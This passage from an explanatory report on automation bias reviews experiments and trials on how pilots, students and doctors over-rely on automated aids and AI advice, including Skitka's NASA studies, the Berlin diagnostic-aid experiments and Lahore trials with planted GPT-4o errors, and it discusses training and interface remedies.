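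Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation bias*, also tested whether making pilots accountable for their performance would reduce such errors, and found no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors, but this correlation may exist only because careful pilots feel more accountable.

### What an aid did to students' vigilance

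The experiments on students measured error rates more fully. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes one in which 80 undergraduates each spent more than an hour on a computer task modelled on flying. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map, and pressed a button when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a waypoint. Half had an aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters told them that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map never were.

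The aid announced 88 of 100 events correctly, missed six and gave a wrong instruction on six. The table shows the average number that students got right. The figure marked "about" is calculated from the others by subtraction.

| What the aid did | Events | Correct without the aid | Correct with the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the right prompt | 88 | 71.85 | 83.03 |
| Stayed silent | 6 | 5.82 | 3.56 |
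| Gave a wrong prompt | 6 | About 6 | 2.08 |
| All events | 100 | 83.68 | 88.67 |

Students with the aid followed 65% of its wrong instructions and missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, compared with 3% for students without it. (Skitka also gives 65% as their accuracy on the unannounced events, but the averages imply 59%, and only 59% fits the reported total.) The aid still helped overall, because students who had it gave about eleven more correct responses on ordinary events and about six fewer on the others. If they had used its good prompts and checked the gauges as the other group did, they would have scored about 95.

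The students underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at 81 or 82% when it was about 94%, so it would have made little sense to try to reduce their errors by telling them the aid was less reliable. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and waypoints made more errors of both kinds, which fits the finding about pilots' sense of accountability.

### Instruction, reminders and a second person

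Skitka's next experiment tested several remedies on 144 students, 48 of whom worked alone and 96 in pairs. One group were told, as usual, that they could check the aid against the gauges and map. A second group were told that they must check every instruction from the aid. A third group also had to check, but first learned what omission and commission errors are, why people make them and how to avoid them. Half the students saw the word "Verify" on the screen with every instruction from the aid.

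| Instruction | Average commission errors out of 6 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| You can verify | 3.84 | 64% |
| You must verify | 3.31 | 55% |
| You must verify, with an explanation of both errors | 2.59 | 43% |

The explanation cut commission errors by about a third compared with the usual instructions. The order to verify had no significant effect on its own, and neither did the word on the screen. None of the remedies reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six, or 31%.

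A likely reason for the difference is that a wrong instruction appears on the screen and prompts the user to check. When the aid shows nothing, the user has to keep scanning the gauges while doing everything else, and an explanation does not give them any more attention to spare. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training cannot prevent the bias. Skitka's result is compatible with that conclusion if "prevent" means eliminate, since the best-instructed group still followed more than two in five wrong instructions.

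The FAA advises pilots to read the mode annunciations after every change or distraction. This may help because pilots then know when to look. But nothing prompts the check if the automation fails without an alert during an uneventful part of the flight.

Adding a second person made no significant difference to either kind of error. If two people each missed 31% of the silent events independently, both would miss only about 10%, or 0.6 out of six. With 48 crews of each size, a drop that large should have been easy to detect. The partners were evidently not independent, perhaps because each relied on the other to watch, or both relied on the aid. The second student also had 75 multiplication problems to do, to simulate a copilot's other work, and had never learned set callouts or when to take over. Skitka mentions that two-person crews of real pilots also showed automation bias in a parallel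 NASA simulation, but that study had no solo pilots for comparison. The experiments therefore do not show that crew resource management fails, but they do suggest that a second person helps little without rules about who monitors what.

Skitka counted errors only where the aid had failed. The students who learned about both errors may also have rejected more of the aid's correct prompts, as the sceptical trainee did in the worked example. The course may therefore have made them trust the aid less without making them better at telling when it was wrong. They were also tested straight after the instruction, whereas pilots have to remember their training for months.

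### Air France 447: losing the automation

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice blocked its speed sensors. Without reliable speed readings, the autopilot disconnected. The pilot flying raised the nose, the aircraft stalled, and the crew did not recover control before it hit the sea, killing all 228 people on board.

The autopilot had already handed over control in this accident, so the crew had to fly by hand at high altitude, where small control movements have large effects. They also failed to act on a correct stall warning, which is closer to under-reliance, though people often cite the accident as an example of too much trust in automation. Misplaced trust may also have played some part, since the French investigators noted that the flight director at times gave indications that could have made the crew think their actions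 were appropriate. In the FAA's *ACT ARC Reco 16-4*, an advisory committee on airline training uses the flight as an example of poor monitoring, which it links to inadequate procedures and training.

Each failure calls for different practice. Hours of hand flying would help a pilot hold the nose at the right angle without an autopilot. They would do little for the pilots in the fire experiment, who presumably could fly the simulator well enough but shut down an engine without confirming the fire. A lecture on automation bias, in turn, would not teach anyone to recover from a stall. The FAA's circular covers both, but an airline that responded only by adding manual flying would do little to reduce automation bias. Training alone may not be enough to correct that bias. Airbus and Boeing have followed different philosophies of cockpit design, and Kahn and colleagues conclude from incidents involving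 both manufacturers' aircraft that a system's interface contributes to the bias even in highly trained pilots.

### Behaviour on ordinary flights

It is hard to tell whether the newer courses have changed what crews do on passenger flights. The FAA says that design, training and operations have improved greatly since 1996, but it does not separate the effect of training from that of better equipment. *New Guidance for Flight Path Management* (Werfelman, 2022) reports that the FAA still saw "vulnerabilities of flight crew automation management" when it drafted its circular, 25 years after Vanderburgh's lecture.

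The circular also reports that pilots on average fly by hand for only a small part of each flight, usually take-off and landing, although the FAA had encouraged more manual flying since 2013. It cites a 2015 report by IATA, the airlines' association, in which pilots failed to notice 44% of a sample of errors in entering data or using the flight computer. The circular also acknowledges that crews drop callouts when they are busy, which is when callouts are most useful.

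These figures don't include a before-and-after comparison. If crews missed 60% of such errors in 1995, for example, 44% would be a real improvement. A small share of manual flying also doesn't prove that pilots ignored their training, because airline policies, busy airspace and the need for precise navigation all favour the autopilot. The figures do show that pilots get much more experience than instruction. A course may take a few days a year, while the same pilot spends hundreds of hours on airline flights watching the autopilot work correctly, which is also why manual skills can fade.

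Airlines already collect data that could help settle more of these questions. Flight recorders show when a crew disconnects the autopilot and how long the crew takes to correct a deviation, and trained observers sometimes ride in the cockpit to record errors and callouts. An airline could introduce a new course at some of its bases first and compare this data with data from its other bases. The FAA recommends using such data to check whether policies work.

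### What regulators propose for machine learning

Pilots can follow the advice to check automation against their expectations only if they know roughly what it should do. Knowing this is harder with machine-learning systems, whose behaviour engineers may not be able to describe completely. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing rules for such systems, starting with those that assist people and those that act under human supervision.

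The second issue of EASA's concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, gives applicants for system approval the first responsibility for users' training. They should state what training and skills they assume users will have, identify any new competencies users need, and address gaps in their training. They should also assess whether the system will erode users' existing skills and, if so, provide training to counter this. The objectives do not specify a syllabus, a number of training hours or a standard that users have to reach.

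EASA turned this work into a formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025, which it says sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. Waller's slides, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, show that the agency was moving over-reliance from its ethics requirements to its human factors requirements, and list a requirement for organisations to "adapt the training to AI". In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) warns that users may trust a system too much or too little, and says that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough. It wants a workable human role that includes training, alerts, and ways to override the system and recover from its failures.

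EASA's proposal for system design may be the most useful one for instructors. In its concept paper, the agency asks for systems that indicate the level of confidence in an output and detect when inputs fall outside the conditions in which performance is guaranteed. Pilots could then learn to check more carefully when a system indicates low confidence or detects such inputs, much as Hawley and colleagues wanted Patriot crews to recognise doubtful conditions. This works only if the signals are reliable. The European and international pilots' associations warn that AI may fail silently or give plausible but wrong answers, according to African Pilot (2026). They ask for "calibrated trust" built on certification, training and operational experience.

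Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework* reports that the US FAA belonged to the group that helped develop the European proposal. The definition of information-handling automation in the FAA's own 2022 circular is broad enough to cover a machine-learning aid, so the advice on reasonableness checks would apply to one. That advice suits some aids better than others. If a camera system reports another aircraft ahead, the pilot can often check by looking out of the window. If a program recommends a new route based on weather and traffic data that the crew cannot see, the pilot may have no rule of thumb to compare it with. Training would then have to supply some other way to tell when the recommendation is wrong.

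## Laboratory training with deliberate failures

In 2010 the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey concluded, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". Accidents are a poor test of this claim because the effects of a crew's training are hard to separate from those of doctrine and experience. In a laboratory, researchers can choose which participants see the aid fail during training and then give everyone the same wrong recommendation.

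The conclusion goes too far if it means that training makes no useful difference. Ten years before the review, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported that explaining the bias to students reduced their commission errors. Meanwhile, Manzey and colleagues at the Berlin Institute of Technology were working on another remedy, letting trainees see the aid fail.

### The Berlin task

The Berlin experiments used a computer simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. The system keeps oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide and temperature within limits by itself until something breaks, such as a valve or a sensor. An automated aid then helps the participant deal with the fault:

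1. An alarm comes on, and the aid displays a diagnosis and a list of actions.
2. The participant can check the diagnosis by clicking on tank levels, gas flows and graphs of recent values. Each reading disappears after ten seconds.
3. The participant orders a repair, which takes 60 seconds, and controls the damaged part by hand in the meantime.
4. If the diagnosis was right, the system recovers. If it was wrong, the fault remains and the participant has to find the real cause.

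Participants also had to record a reading every minute and click an icon whenever it appeared, so that other work competed for their attention.

The aid can fail by missing a fault, which invites omission errors, or by giving a wrong diagnosis, which invites commission errors.

Complacency is usually hard to measure because nobody knows how much checking would have been enough. In this task the researchers did know, because they had established which readings would confirm or refute each diagnosis. They calculated the share of those readings that a participant opened before ordering the repair, so someone who opened three out of four scored 0.75. To measure complacency about the alarm, they counted the readings that a participant opened in the two minutes before a fault, while the aid was reporting nothing wrong.

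All participants learned to find faults by hand before they used the aid, an order of training that Hawley and colleagues considered for Patriot crews.

### Wrong diagnoses and missed alarms

In early work, the Berlin researchers gave some trainees wrong diagnoses during practice and only told others that the aid could fail. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey report in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008) that trainees who had received wrong diagnoses later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly, but looked at the readings no more often than the others when no alarm was on.

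That experiment had only 24 participants. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) report that 21% of them, or about five people, followed a wrong diagnosis in the test. These participants had generally checked less than the others. Five errors are too few to test well whether the training reduced commission errors as well as complacency.

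Bahner and colleagues then tested the other kind of failure, in which the aid misses a fault. They recruited 24 engineering students and excluded one who did not follow the procedure. The students practised finding faults by hand in a four-hour session and learned to use the aid on another day. The researchers told all of them that the aid could fail and warned them to cross-check it. During practice, the aid handled all ten faults correctly for one group but missed two of the ten for the other. To make sure that students noticed these failures, the researchers had them record every fault and gave them feedback after each 20-minute unit. Because the training combined failures with feedback, the experiment cannot separate their effects.

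The test lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. The aid missed the 10th and 13th, gave a wrong diagnosis for the 14th and handled the rest correctly.

| Behaviour in the test | Warned only | Warned, and met missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute before a fault | 14.43 | 19.06 |
| Overlooked the first fault that the aid missed | 80% | 18.2% |
| Overlooked the second fault that the aid missed | 22.2% | 18.2% |
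| Share of relevant readings opened to check a diagnosis | About 60% | About 60% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

The groups were small. The percentages for the first missed fault are consistent with eight of ten students in one group and two of eleven in the other. Even so, a difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

The students who had only heard a warning caught up as soon as the aid missed a fault in the test, apparently because that one failure taught them what the others had learned in training. The benefit of the training was that students learned this before the first failure that counted. In a cockpit or an air-defence battery, people may die in that first failure, so it is better for crews to experience one in a simulator beforehand.

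### Distrust of the part that failed

The most likely explanation is that people learn to distrust the function they saw fail, rather than the whole aid. Trainees who experienced wrong diagnoses checked diagnoses more carefully, and those who experienced missed alarms paid more attention when no alarm was on. Bahner and colleagues consider this desirable because people's trust in each part of a system should match how reliable that part is.

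The commission errors are weaker evidence for this explanation than they seem. By the 14th fault, the aid had missed two faults in the test itself, so both groups had experienced missed alarms. They could have been equally likely to follow the wrong diagnosis even if missed alarms made people distrust the whole aid. The first nine faults are a cleaner comparison because the aid had not yet failed in the test. Even then, students who had experienced missed alarms in training checked the diagnoses no more than the others did. Later, 17 of the 23 students accepted a wrong diagnosis even though the aid had just failed to report a fault.

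Bahner and colleagues cite a contrary experiment by Muir and Moray (1996), in which distrust spread from one function to another, and a modest spread could easily go undetected in groups of about a dozen students. But a later experiment supports the explanation. Participants trained with an aid that was reliable, sometimes gave wrong diagnoses or sometimes missed faults, then took a three-hour test a week later. Those who had trained with missed faults showed very strong automation bias when the aid gave a wrong diagnosis. The differences in trust from training disappeared during the test, so there is reason to doubt that the effects of such training last without repetition.

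If people learn this way, instructors need to demonstrate a failure of every important function. The Army's exercises after 2003 included incidents like the Patriot shootdowns. An exercise with a misidentified aircraft might teach a crew to question identifications, but it would not necessarily teach a director to check whether an order to ready the launchers would trigger an automatic shot, as an order did with the F-18.

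The functions of a general-purpose AI model are harder to list, because the same program may summarise a file, do a calculation and recommend a decision. A trainee who has seen it invent a reference may learn only to check references.

### One failure and twenty successes

A lesson from one failure might wear off once the aid works well again. *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) describes an experiment on this with 88 engineering students, which Manzey and colleagues later reported in more detail. The researchers expected two processes to compete. Each correct diagnosis by the aid would raise trust, so the person would check a little less, usually suffer no harm and then check less still. A failure would have the opposite effect, and a stronger one.

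Students first had to pass a 45-minute test of finding and managing faults by hand. They then used a version of the aid that carried out the whole repair once they confirmed its diagnosis. The researchers warned everyone that the aid was not perfect and that they should always cross-check it. For half the students, its first diagnosis was wrong. The aid then gave either five correct diagnoses in half an hour or 20 in two hours, and finally a wrong one. The table shows how many students followed this last diagnosis.

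| Correct diagnoses before the final failure | No earlier failure | An earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Total | 9 of 44 (20%) | 2 of 44 (5%) |

Students who had already seen the aid fail were less than a quarter as likely to follow the final wrong diagnosis. The difference is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, but it would not have been if the group that had seen a failure had made one more error.

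In the groups that worked for two hours, students' trust ratings dropped sharply after the early failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. Yet these students kept checking carefully throughout. They skipped 2.6% of the necessary readings, compared with 8% in the group without an early failure. Researchers who had only asked about trust would have concluded that the effect of the failure had mostly worn off.

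A longer run of correct diagnoses did not significantly increase errors, contrary to what the researchers expected. Among students who had seen no failure, errors were somewhat rarer after 20 correct diagnoses than after five. Complacency may develop within the first half hour or take much longer than two hours, and this experiment cannot distinguish between the two. Among students who had seen an early failure, errors rose from none to two. This could mean the lesson was fading, but two errors are far too few to tell.

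### Looking without seeing

Some people follow wrong advice even after checking everything they should. Manzey and colleagues first examined this in an experiment with 56 engineering students, most of whom had some version of the aid. When the aid first gave a wrong diagnosis, 18 students followed it. Seven had skipped some of the necessary checks, but the other 11 had opened every reading needed to see that the diagnosis was wrong.

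In the experiment with 88 students, the researchers stopped the simulation as soon as a student had accepted or rejected the final diagnosis, and asked what the student had seen. Of the 11 who accepted it, six had not checked fully. Four of the other five could not correctly report the readings they had just opened. Three of these four said that the nitrogen flow was normal, as the aid's diagnosis implied, although it was much lower than normal. Only the fifth student knew that the readings contradicted the aid, and he could not clearly explain why he had followed it. All but four of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis could recall everything they had checked.

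In these two experiments and the one on missed alarms, about 19 of the 46 people who followed a wrong diagnosis had looked at all the evidence against it. This helps to explain why telling people to verify achieves so little. They can look as instructed without paying attention to what they see, and an instructor who only counted their checks would not notice.

In the experiment with 56 students, those who caught the error slowed down when a reading did not fit the diagnosis, while the others spent no longer on it than usual. It might therefore help to require trainees to say what a reading should show before they open it, though the Berlin researchers did not test this. Pilots do something similar when they compare the flight computer's figures with a rule of thumb.

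### The cost in rejected good advice

Like Skitka, the Berlin researchers counted errors only where the aid had failed, so a trainee who rejected every diagnosis would have scored perfectly. Their results cover over-reliance but not under-reliance, because the researchers do not report how often trainees rejected a correct diagnosis.

The extra checking probably did little harm in this task, because a doubtful trainee could open the readings, see whether a diagnosis was right, and then accept good advice. Among students who worked for two hours, those who had seen an early failure took no measurably longer to decide. In the terms of the worked example, the extra checks should have made them better at telling right advice from wrong (a higher d′) without making them more inclined to reject advice (a higher c).

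Many modern AI systems give the user much less to check. If a program predicts that a patient will deteriorate next week, no gauge can show today whether the prediction is right. A user who has learned to doubt the program may only be able to act on that doubt by rejecting more of its advice, which would lower accuracy if the program is usually right. Training with deliberate failures therefore suits aids whose advice people can verify in the time available.

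The benefit also depends on how often the aid fails. If one diagnosis in 100 is wrong and training reduces acceptance of wrong diagnoses from 20.4% to 4.5%, as the early failure did, the training prevents one wrong repair in about 630 diagnoses. That benefit could easily justify a few extra clicks if a wrong repair might kill the crew, but perhaps not if a wrong repair only wastes a minute.

Instructors have to plant failures because a good aid may make no errors during practice. If an aid is right 95% of the time, a trainee who works through 20 practice cases has a 64% chance of seeing at least one error. If it is right 99% of the time, the chance is only 18%, and the trainee would need about 300 cases to have a 95% chance of seeing one. However, planted failures make the aid look worse than it is. In the missed-alarm experiment, the aid failed on two of the ten practice faults. A trainee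 who took that as the normal rate could reject good advice, so instructors should also state the aid's real error rate.

In Skitka's first experiment, students who thought the aid failed more often tended to make fewer errors. This does not show that letting trainees believe the aid often fails would improve their performance, because students who checked more would have noticed more failures and so given higher estimates of the failure rate.

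### Lessons about AI and where it goes wrong

The spacecraft aid followed a script, but newer calibration training prepares people for systems that have learned from data, and it often starts with a lesson in how those systems work. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) describes a role-playing lesson on how a language model is trained. People who took the lesson scored 55.2 on an AI literacy scale, compared with 51.4 for a control group. They scored much higher on data literacy (5.51 against 4.41) and somewhat higher on understanding AI's advantages and disadvantages (5.78 against 5.48), but almost the same on recognising AI persuasion (5.53 against 5.42).

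Someone may understand how a language model learns and still be unable to tell which of its answers are wrong, so a higher AI literacy score is not evidence that a person relies on AI more appropriately.

*Onboarding* is a more specific kind of training, in which people see examples of what an AI system gets right and wrong before they start to use it, so that they can learn where it is unreliable. The aim is close to the "situation-specific trust" that Hawley and colleagues wanted for Patriot crews.

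The earlier worked example shows what onboarding could achieve. The aid is right in 900 of 1,000 cases and the trainee in 800. Suppose now that 150 of the cases are blurred images, that the aid gets 60 of these wrong, and that the trainee is right 80% of the time on blurred and clear images alike. If onboarding teaches the trainee to follow the aid on clear images and ignore it on blurred ones, the result is:

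| Policy | Correct of 850 clear images | Correct of 150 blurred images | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow the aid | 810 | 90 | 900 |
| Follow the aid only on clear images | 810 | 120 | 930 |

A trainee who relies on their own reading of blurred images avoids 48 of the aid's errors but gets 18 cases wrong by rejecting correct advice, a net gain of 30 correct answers. The trainee does not have to judge each recommendation separately, but must recognise blurred images and read them more accurately than the aid does.

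The lesson can also go out of date. If an update makes the aid 95% accurate on blurred images, a trainee who still ignores it on those images will get about 22 fewer answers right. Major AI companies now release new models within months or even weeks of each other, far faster than Patriot's firing rules changed, so onboarding for one version could become harmful with the next.

Practice with feedback could teach such patterns without an instructor describing them. The trainee answers, sees the aid's advice, makes a final decision and then learns the correct answer. The dengue experiment by von Felten and colleagues suggests that people can learn a pattern in an aid's errors from experience, but may then reject its good advice as well. Feedback therefore has to cover cases where the trainee wrongly rejected the aid's advice as well as those where they wrongly followed it.

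Attempts to improve reliance on AI have had mixed results. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 papers and counted seven with a positive effect on appropriate reliance, five with a negative effect and six with no clear effect. These counts cover interventions in general, not only training. A sensible-looking lesson may not help, so a developer should test it for both kinds of error before using it.

### Changing the interface instead

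Designers can also change the aid so that using it well depends less on what users remember from a course. *Engaging with AI* (2025) reports that written explanations left people's reliance fairly steady, while showing the AI's confidence led people to follow it more when it was right and less when it was wrong. Showing confidence helps only if the AI is more confident when it is right. Questions designed to make people think may overload them or lead them to reject good advice.

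*Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes an interface that adapts to the user's trust. When trust is low, the AI adds an explanation supporting its advice and makes the user wait 15 seconds before the final decision. A course cannot adapt to a user's doubts as they arise. The experiment measures both under-reliance and the sum of under-reliance and over-reliance. If the explanation only made people more willing to accept any advice, under-reliance would fall but the sum might not.

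Another option is to make people commit to an answer before they see the advice, so they cannot simply copy it. Someone reading an X-ray would also have to search the whole image before seeing which areas the program had marked, which might reduce omission errors.

Studies of reliance often have people decide before they see the AI's advice, but mainly to measure reliance. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 papers, of which 20 used a procedure with more than one step and four showed the advice together with the case. Some papers did both, but at most four could have compared the two approaches. In the other papers, findings about people who decided first do not show that deciding first improved their judgment.

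Deciding before seeing the aid's advice may also protect people from its errors but make them too reluctant to correct their own. Berger and colleagues pooled judgments from people who had all answered before seeing the advice, and these people mostly kept their answers even when the advice was right.

This order also takes time. A pilot cannot work out a manoeuvre before hearing the command from TCAS. In the Berlin task, participants would have to diagnose every fault by hand before seeing the aid's diagnosis, which would lose most of the time the aid saves. The order also would not help when the aid misses a fault, because the participant would have no sign that there was something to decide.

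Manzey and colleagues also tested making the aid do less. In the experiment with 56 students, one version only diagnosed the fault, another also recommended actions, and a third carried out the actions once the student approved. Students with the third version diagnosed faults fastest, but they skipped more checks on the most complex faults. Of the three groups with the aid, only they did not get better at managing faults by hand. All three groups were about equally likely to follow the first wrong diagnosis, so making the aid do less did not reduce commission errors. However, a 2001 experiment by Sarter and Schroeder, on pilots dealing with icing, found that wrong advice did more harm when the aid also recommended an action.

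### From students to professionals

The Berlin participants were a reasonable choice because they had hours of practice, and Manzey and colleagues regard engineering students as more or less similar to the people who would operate such systems. But the students had used the aid for a few hours at most, and nobody would die if they chose the wrong repair. A control-room operator may see thousands of correct alarms over several years. The longest session in Berlin contained only 20 correct diagnoses between failures, so it could not show how well a lesson lasts through that much experience.

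The participants also knew that they were in an experiment, and the researchers had told them that the aid could fail. This probably made them more alert than people doing a familiar job. If so, commission errors could be more common on the job than in the laboratory, which would leave more room for training to help. But the benefit of training might also fade faster, because people on an ordinary shift have fewer reminders that the aid can fail. The Berlin results do not show which of these effects is larger.

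The share of participants who followed a wrong diagnosis also varied among the Berlin experiments, from about 20% to about 75%, although the task and the kind of participant were similar. Seemingly minor details, such as how hard a diagnosis was to check, may therefore matter as much as the training. An airline or a hospital cannot expect its own course to match the reduction from 20% to 5%.

Professionals may also start from a different level of reliance than other people. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compares tutors with people recruited through Prolific, an online research platform, on decisions about tutoring. It measures under-reliance as the share of cases in which the AI was right but the person's answer was wrong. Tutors under-relied significantly more than the Prolific group when the AI gave only a label, highlighted text, or combined highlighting with reasoning. The two groups did not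 differ significantly without AI suggestions, so the tutors were probably not just worse at the task. If other experts are equally reluctant to take advice, a course that mainly shows them an aid's failures could make them reject even more good advice.

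## Trials with doctors trained to check AI

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, Ayesha Ali and colleagues have run three randomised trials in Lahore, Pakistan, with doctors who had already taken a course on large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. The first compared doctors who could use a model with doctors who could not. In the second, the researchers planted errors in the model's advice, and in the third they added signals meant to show when the advice was doubtful. The trials show a good deal about how such doctors use AI, but not whether the course improved their judgment, because every participant had taken it.

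### The course and the cases

Doctors in the access trial and the planted-error trial had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts for them and how to evaluate their answers critically. LUMS, the Lahore university that led the research, says the training included recognising when the AI gets things wrong. The registry entries for all three trials set a minimum of 10 hours, with hands-on practice in writing prompts and evaluating content. The entries list topics but don't describe exercises, so it is unclear whether doctors practised on wrong answers and got feedback, as the engineering students in Berlin did.

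Each doctor had about 75 minutes for up to six *vignettes*, or written descriptions of a patient. For the signals trial, the researchers adapted real cases into vignettes that gave the patient's main complaint, history, examination findings and first laboratory results. In all three trials, graders marked the answers without knowing which group a doctor was in. A full answer consisted of three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, the most likely diagnosis and up to three next steps.

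### What access to a model added

An earlier American trial had a similar format, but its doctors had received no such course. In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave half of 50 doctors access to GPT-4, an OpenAI model (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). Eight of the 50 had never used it, and six had used it only once. Doctors with the model had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those with their usual resources, a difference of 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). The model alone scored 92%.

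The first Lahore trial, reported in *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, had a very different result. It enrolled 60 doctors, of whom 58 finished. Half could use GPT-4o, a later model. The others could use PubMed, Google without its AI summaries, or any other resource except a language model, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *The Impact of Large Language Models on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a copy of the registry entry. Doctors with the model averaged 71.4% and the others 42.6%. After adjustment, the difference was 27.5 points, with an interval from 22.8 to 32.2. The model saved no measurable time.

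The course may not explain why having a model raised scores by 2 points in the United States and 27.5 in Pakistan. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work as suggesting that doctors may benefit more when they also get AI-literacy training. But doctors with a model scored about the same in both countries, 76% in the United States and 71% in Pakistan, while those without one scored 74% and 43%. The Pakistani doctors had more room to improve, whether because the cases were harder for them, the marking was stricter or their usual resources helped less. They also had a newer model and 15 more minutes than the American doctors.

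Large gains don't seem to require a course either. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* describes a trial, not built around AI training, in which students with GPT-4o named the right diagnosis 77.5% of the time, against 32.4% for those without it. *AI Consilium* (2026) mentions another trial, by Everett and colleagues, in which doctors improved whether they saw the AI's opinion before or after giving their own.

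The access trial contained no planted errors, so it provides little evidence about how doctors handled wrong advice. They do seem to have missed some good advice, because the model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who were using it (interval 5.5 to 17.5). Part of this gap may be due to under-reliance and part to poor prompting, since a doctor who asks a vague question may never see the model's best answer. Goh and colleagues had refined their prompt before they tested GPT-4 alone, and they thought prompting might explain part of the similar gap in their trial.

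Copying the model every time would have raised the average but made the results worse in some cases. LUMS reports that doctors did better than the AI in 31% of cases. Qazi said these involved "red flags, contextual factors" that the AI seemed to have missed.

### How an error gets into a diagnosis

According to *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, MedPath's copy of that trial's registry entry, the planted errors were supposed to be subtle, serious and "identifiable by trained doctors". The following case is invented but uses the trials' format.

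A 41-year-old woman has been vomiting for three days and feels dizzy. Over the past four months she has lost eight kilograms and felt constantly tired. She had tuberculosis in her twenties. Her blood pressure is 88/54, and the creases of her palms have turned dark. Blood tests show low sodium, high potassium and normal kidney function.

The best diagnosis is adrenal insufficiency, in which the adrenal glands make too little of certain hormones. It explains all of the findings, and tuberculosis can cause it by damaging these glands. Without hormone treatment, adrenal insufficiency can kill quickly.

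Now suppose that the AI's advice is "gastroenteritis with dehydration", a gut infection, based on the vomiting, low blood pressure and low sodium, and that it recommends fluids and a stool test. A doctor who checks these findings against the case will confirm them all. But the advice leaves out findings that the diagnosis doesn't explain. Vomiting usually lowers potassium, and a gut infection that began three days ago doesn't darken the palms or account for four months of weight loss. To catch the error, the doctor has to go back to the case and look for what the diagnosis fails to explain, which someone who has learned only to "verify the output" might never do.

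How much this mistake costs depends heavily on the scoring. AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), the planted-error trial's original plan, gave 2 points for the best choice of most likely diagnosis. The entry that MedPath copied gives 18. Suppose that a doctor lists adrenal insufficiency as a possibility but ranks gastroenteritis first, and that graders mark the findings once for each of the three diagnoses:

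| Part of the answer | Original plan | Later registry entry |
|---|---|---|
| Three plausible diagnoses | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Findings in favour, all correct | 6 of 6 | 3 of 3 |
| Findings against, one missed | 4 of 6 | 2 of 3 |
| Most likely diagnosis, wrong | 0 of 2 | 0 of 18 |
| Next steps, one of three correct | 2 of 6 | 1 of 3 |
| Total | 15 of 23 (65%) | 9 of 30 (30%) |

The heavier weighting makes some sense, since a patient gains little from a well-argued list with the wrong disease at the top. But it makes the score mostly a test of one answer. It also prevents direct comparison with scores from the access trial, for which Akhtar (2025), in *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support*, registered the lighter weighting.

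### What the planted errors did

In the second trial, 44 doctors could consult recommendations from GPT-4o or ignore them. One group saw the recommendations unmodified. The other saw deliberate errors in three of the six cases, in random order. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* gives these results:

| | Unmodified advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
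|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Score for the most likely diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages understate the loss in the three flawed cases, because both groups saw the same good advice in the other three. If the groups did equally well on the cases with good advice, the loss would be 28 points per flawed case, or about 37 points on the most likely diagnosis. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. The advice could not have misled the others, so the 28-point loss would be about 40 points among those who consulted it.

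But the groups may not have done equally well on the other three cases. A doctor who notices an AI mistake may start to doubt the next answer, even if it is right. If this doubt lowered scores by 4 points on each case with good advice, the loss on each flawed case would be 24 points rather than 28. An overall average can't separate the loss from flawed advice from the loss from doubting good advice, although the two call for opposite changes to a course.

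A bigger problem with attributing the whole difference to automation bias is that the comparison group had good advice in every case. A doctor who spotted all three planted errors, ignored the advice and worked alone would show no automation bias, but would probably still score lower than a colleague with a correct answer on the screen. In the access trial, having the model raised scores by 27.5 points, about as much as the 28 points lost per flawed case. The cases and scoring differed, so we can't subtract one number from the other, but some of the loss, and perhaps a lot of it, could come from not having good advice.

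At least some of it is probably misplaced trust. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. Inexperienced readers chose the right category 19.8% of the time when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 79.7% when it was right. For very experienced readers, the figures were 45.5% and 82.3%. This comparison has the same weakness, but the inexperienced readers would presumably have done better than 19.8% without any suggestion.

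Researchers need to know how the same doctors would perform alone to measure the harm properly. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists classified cases unaided and then again with AI. Correct advice raised their accuracy by 3% and incorrect advice lowered it by 7%, far smaller effects than those seen in the radiologists. The Lahore trial could have obtained a similar baseline by adding a group that received no advice.

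### A traffic light beside the advice

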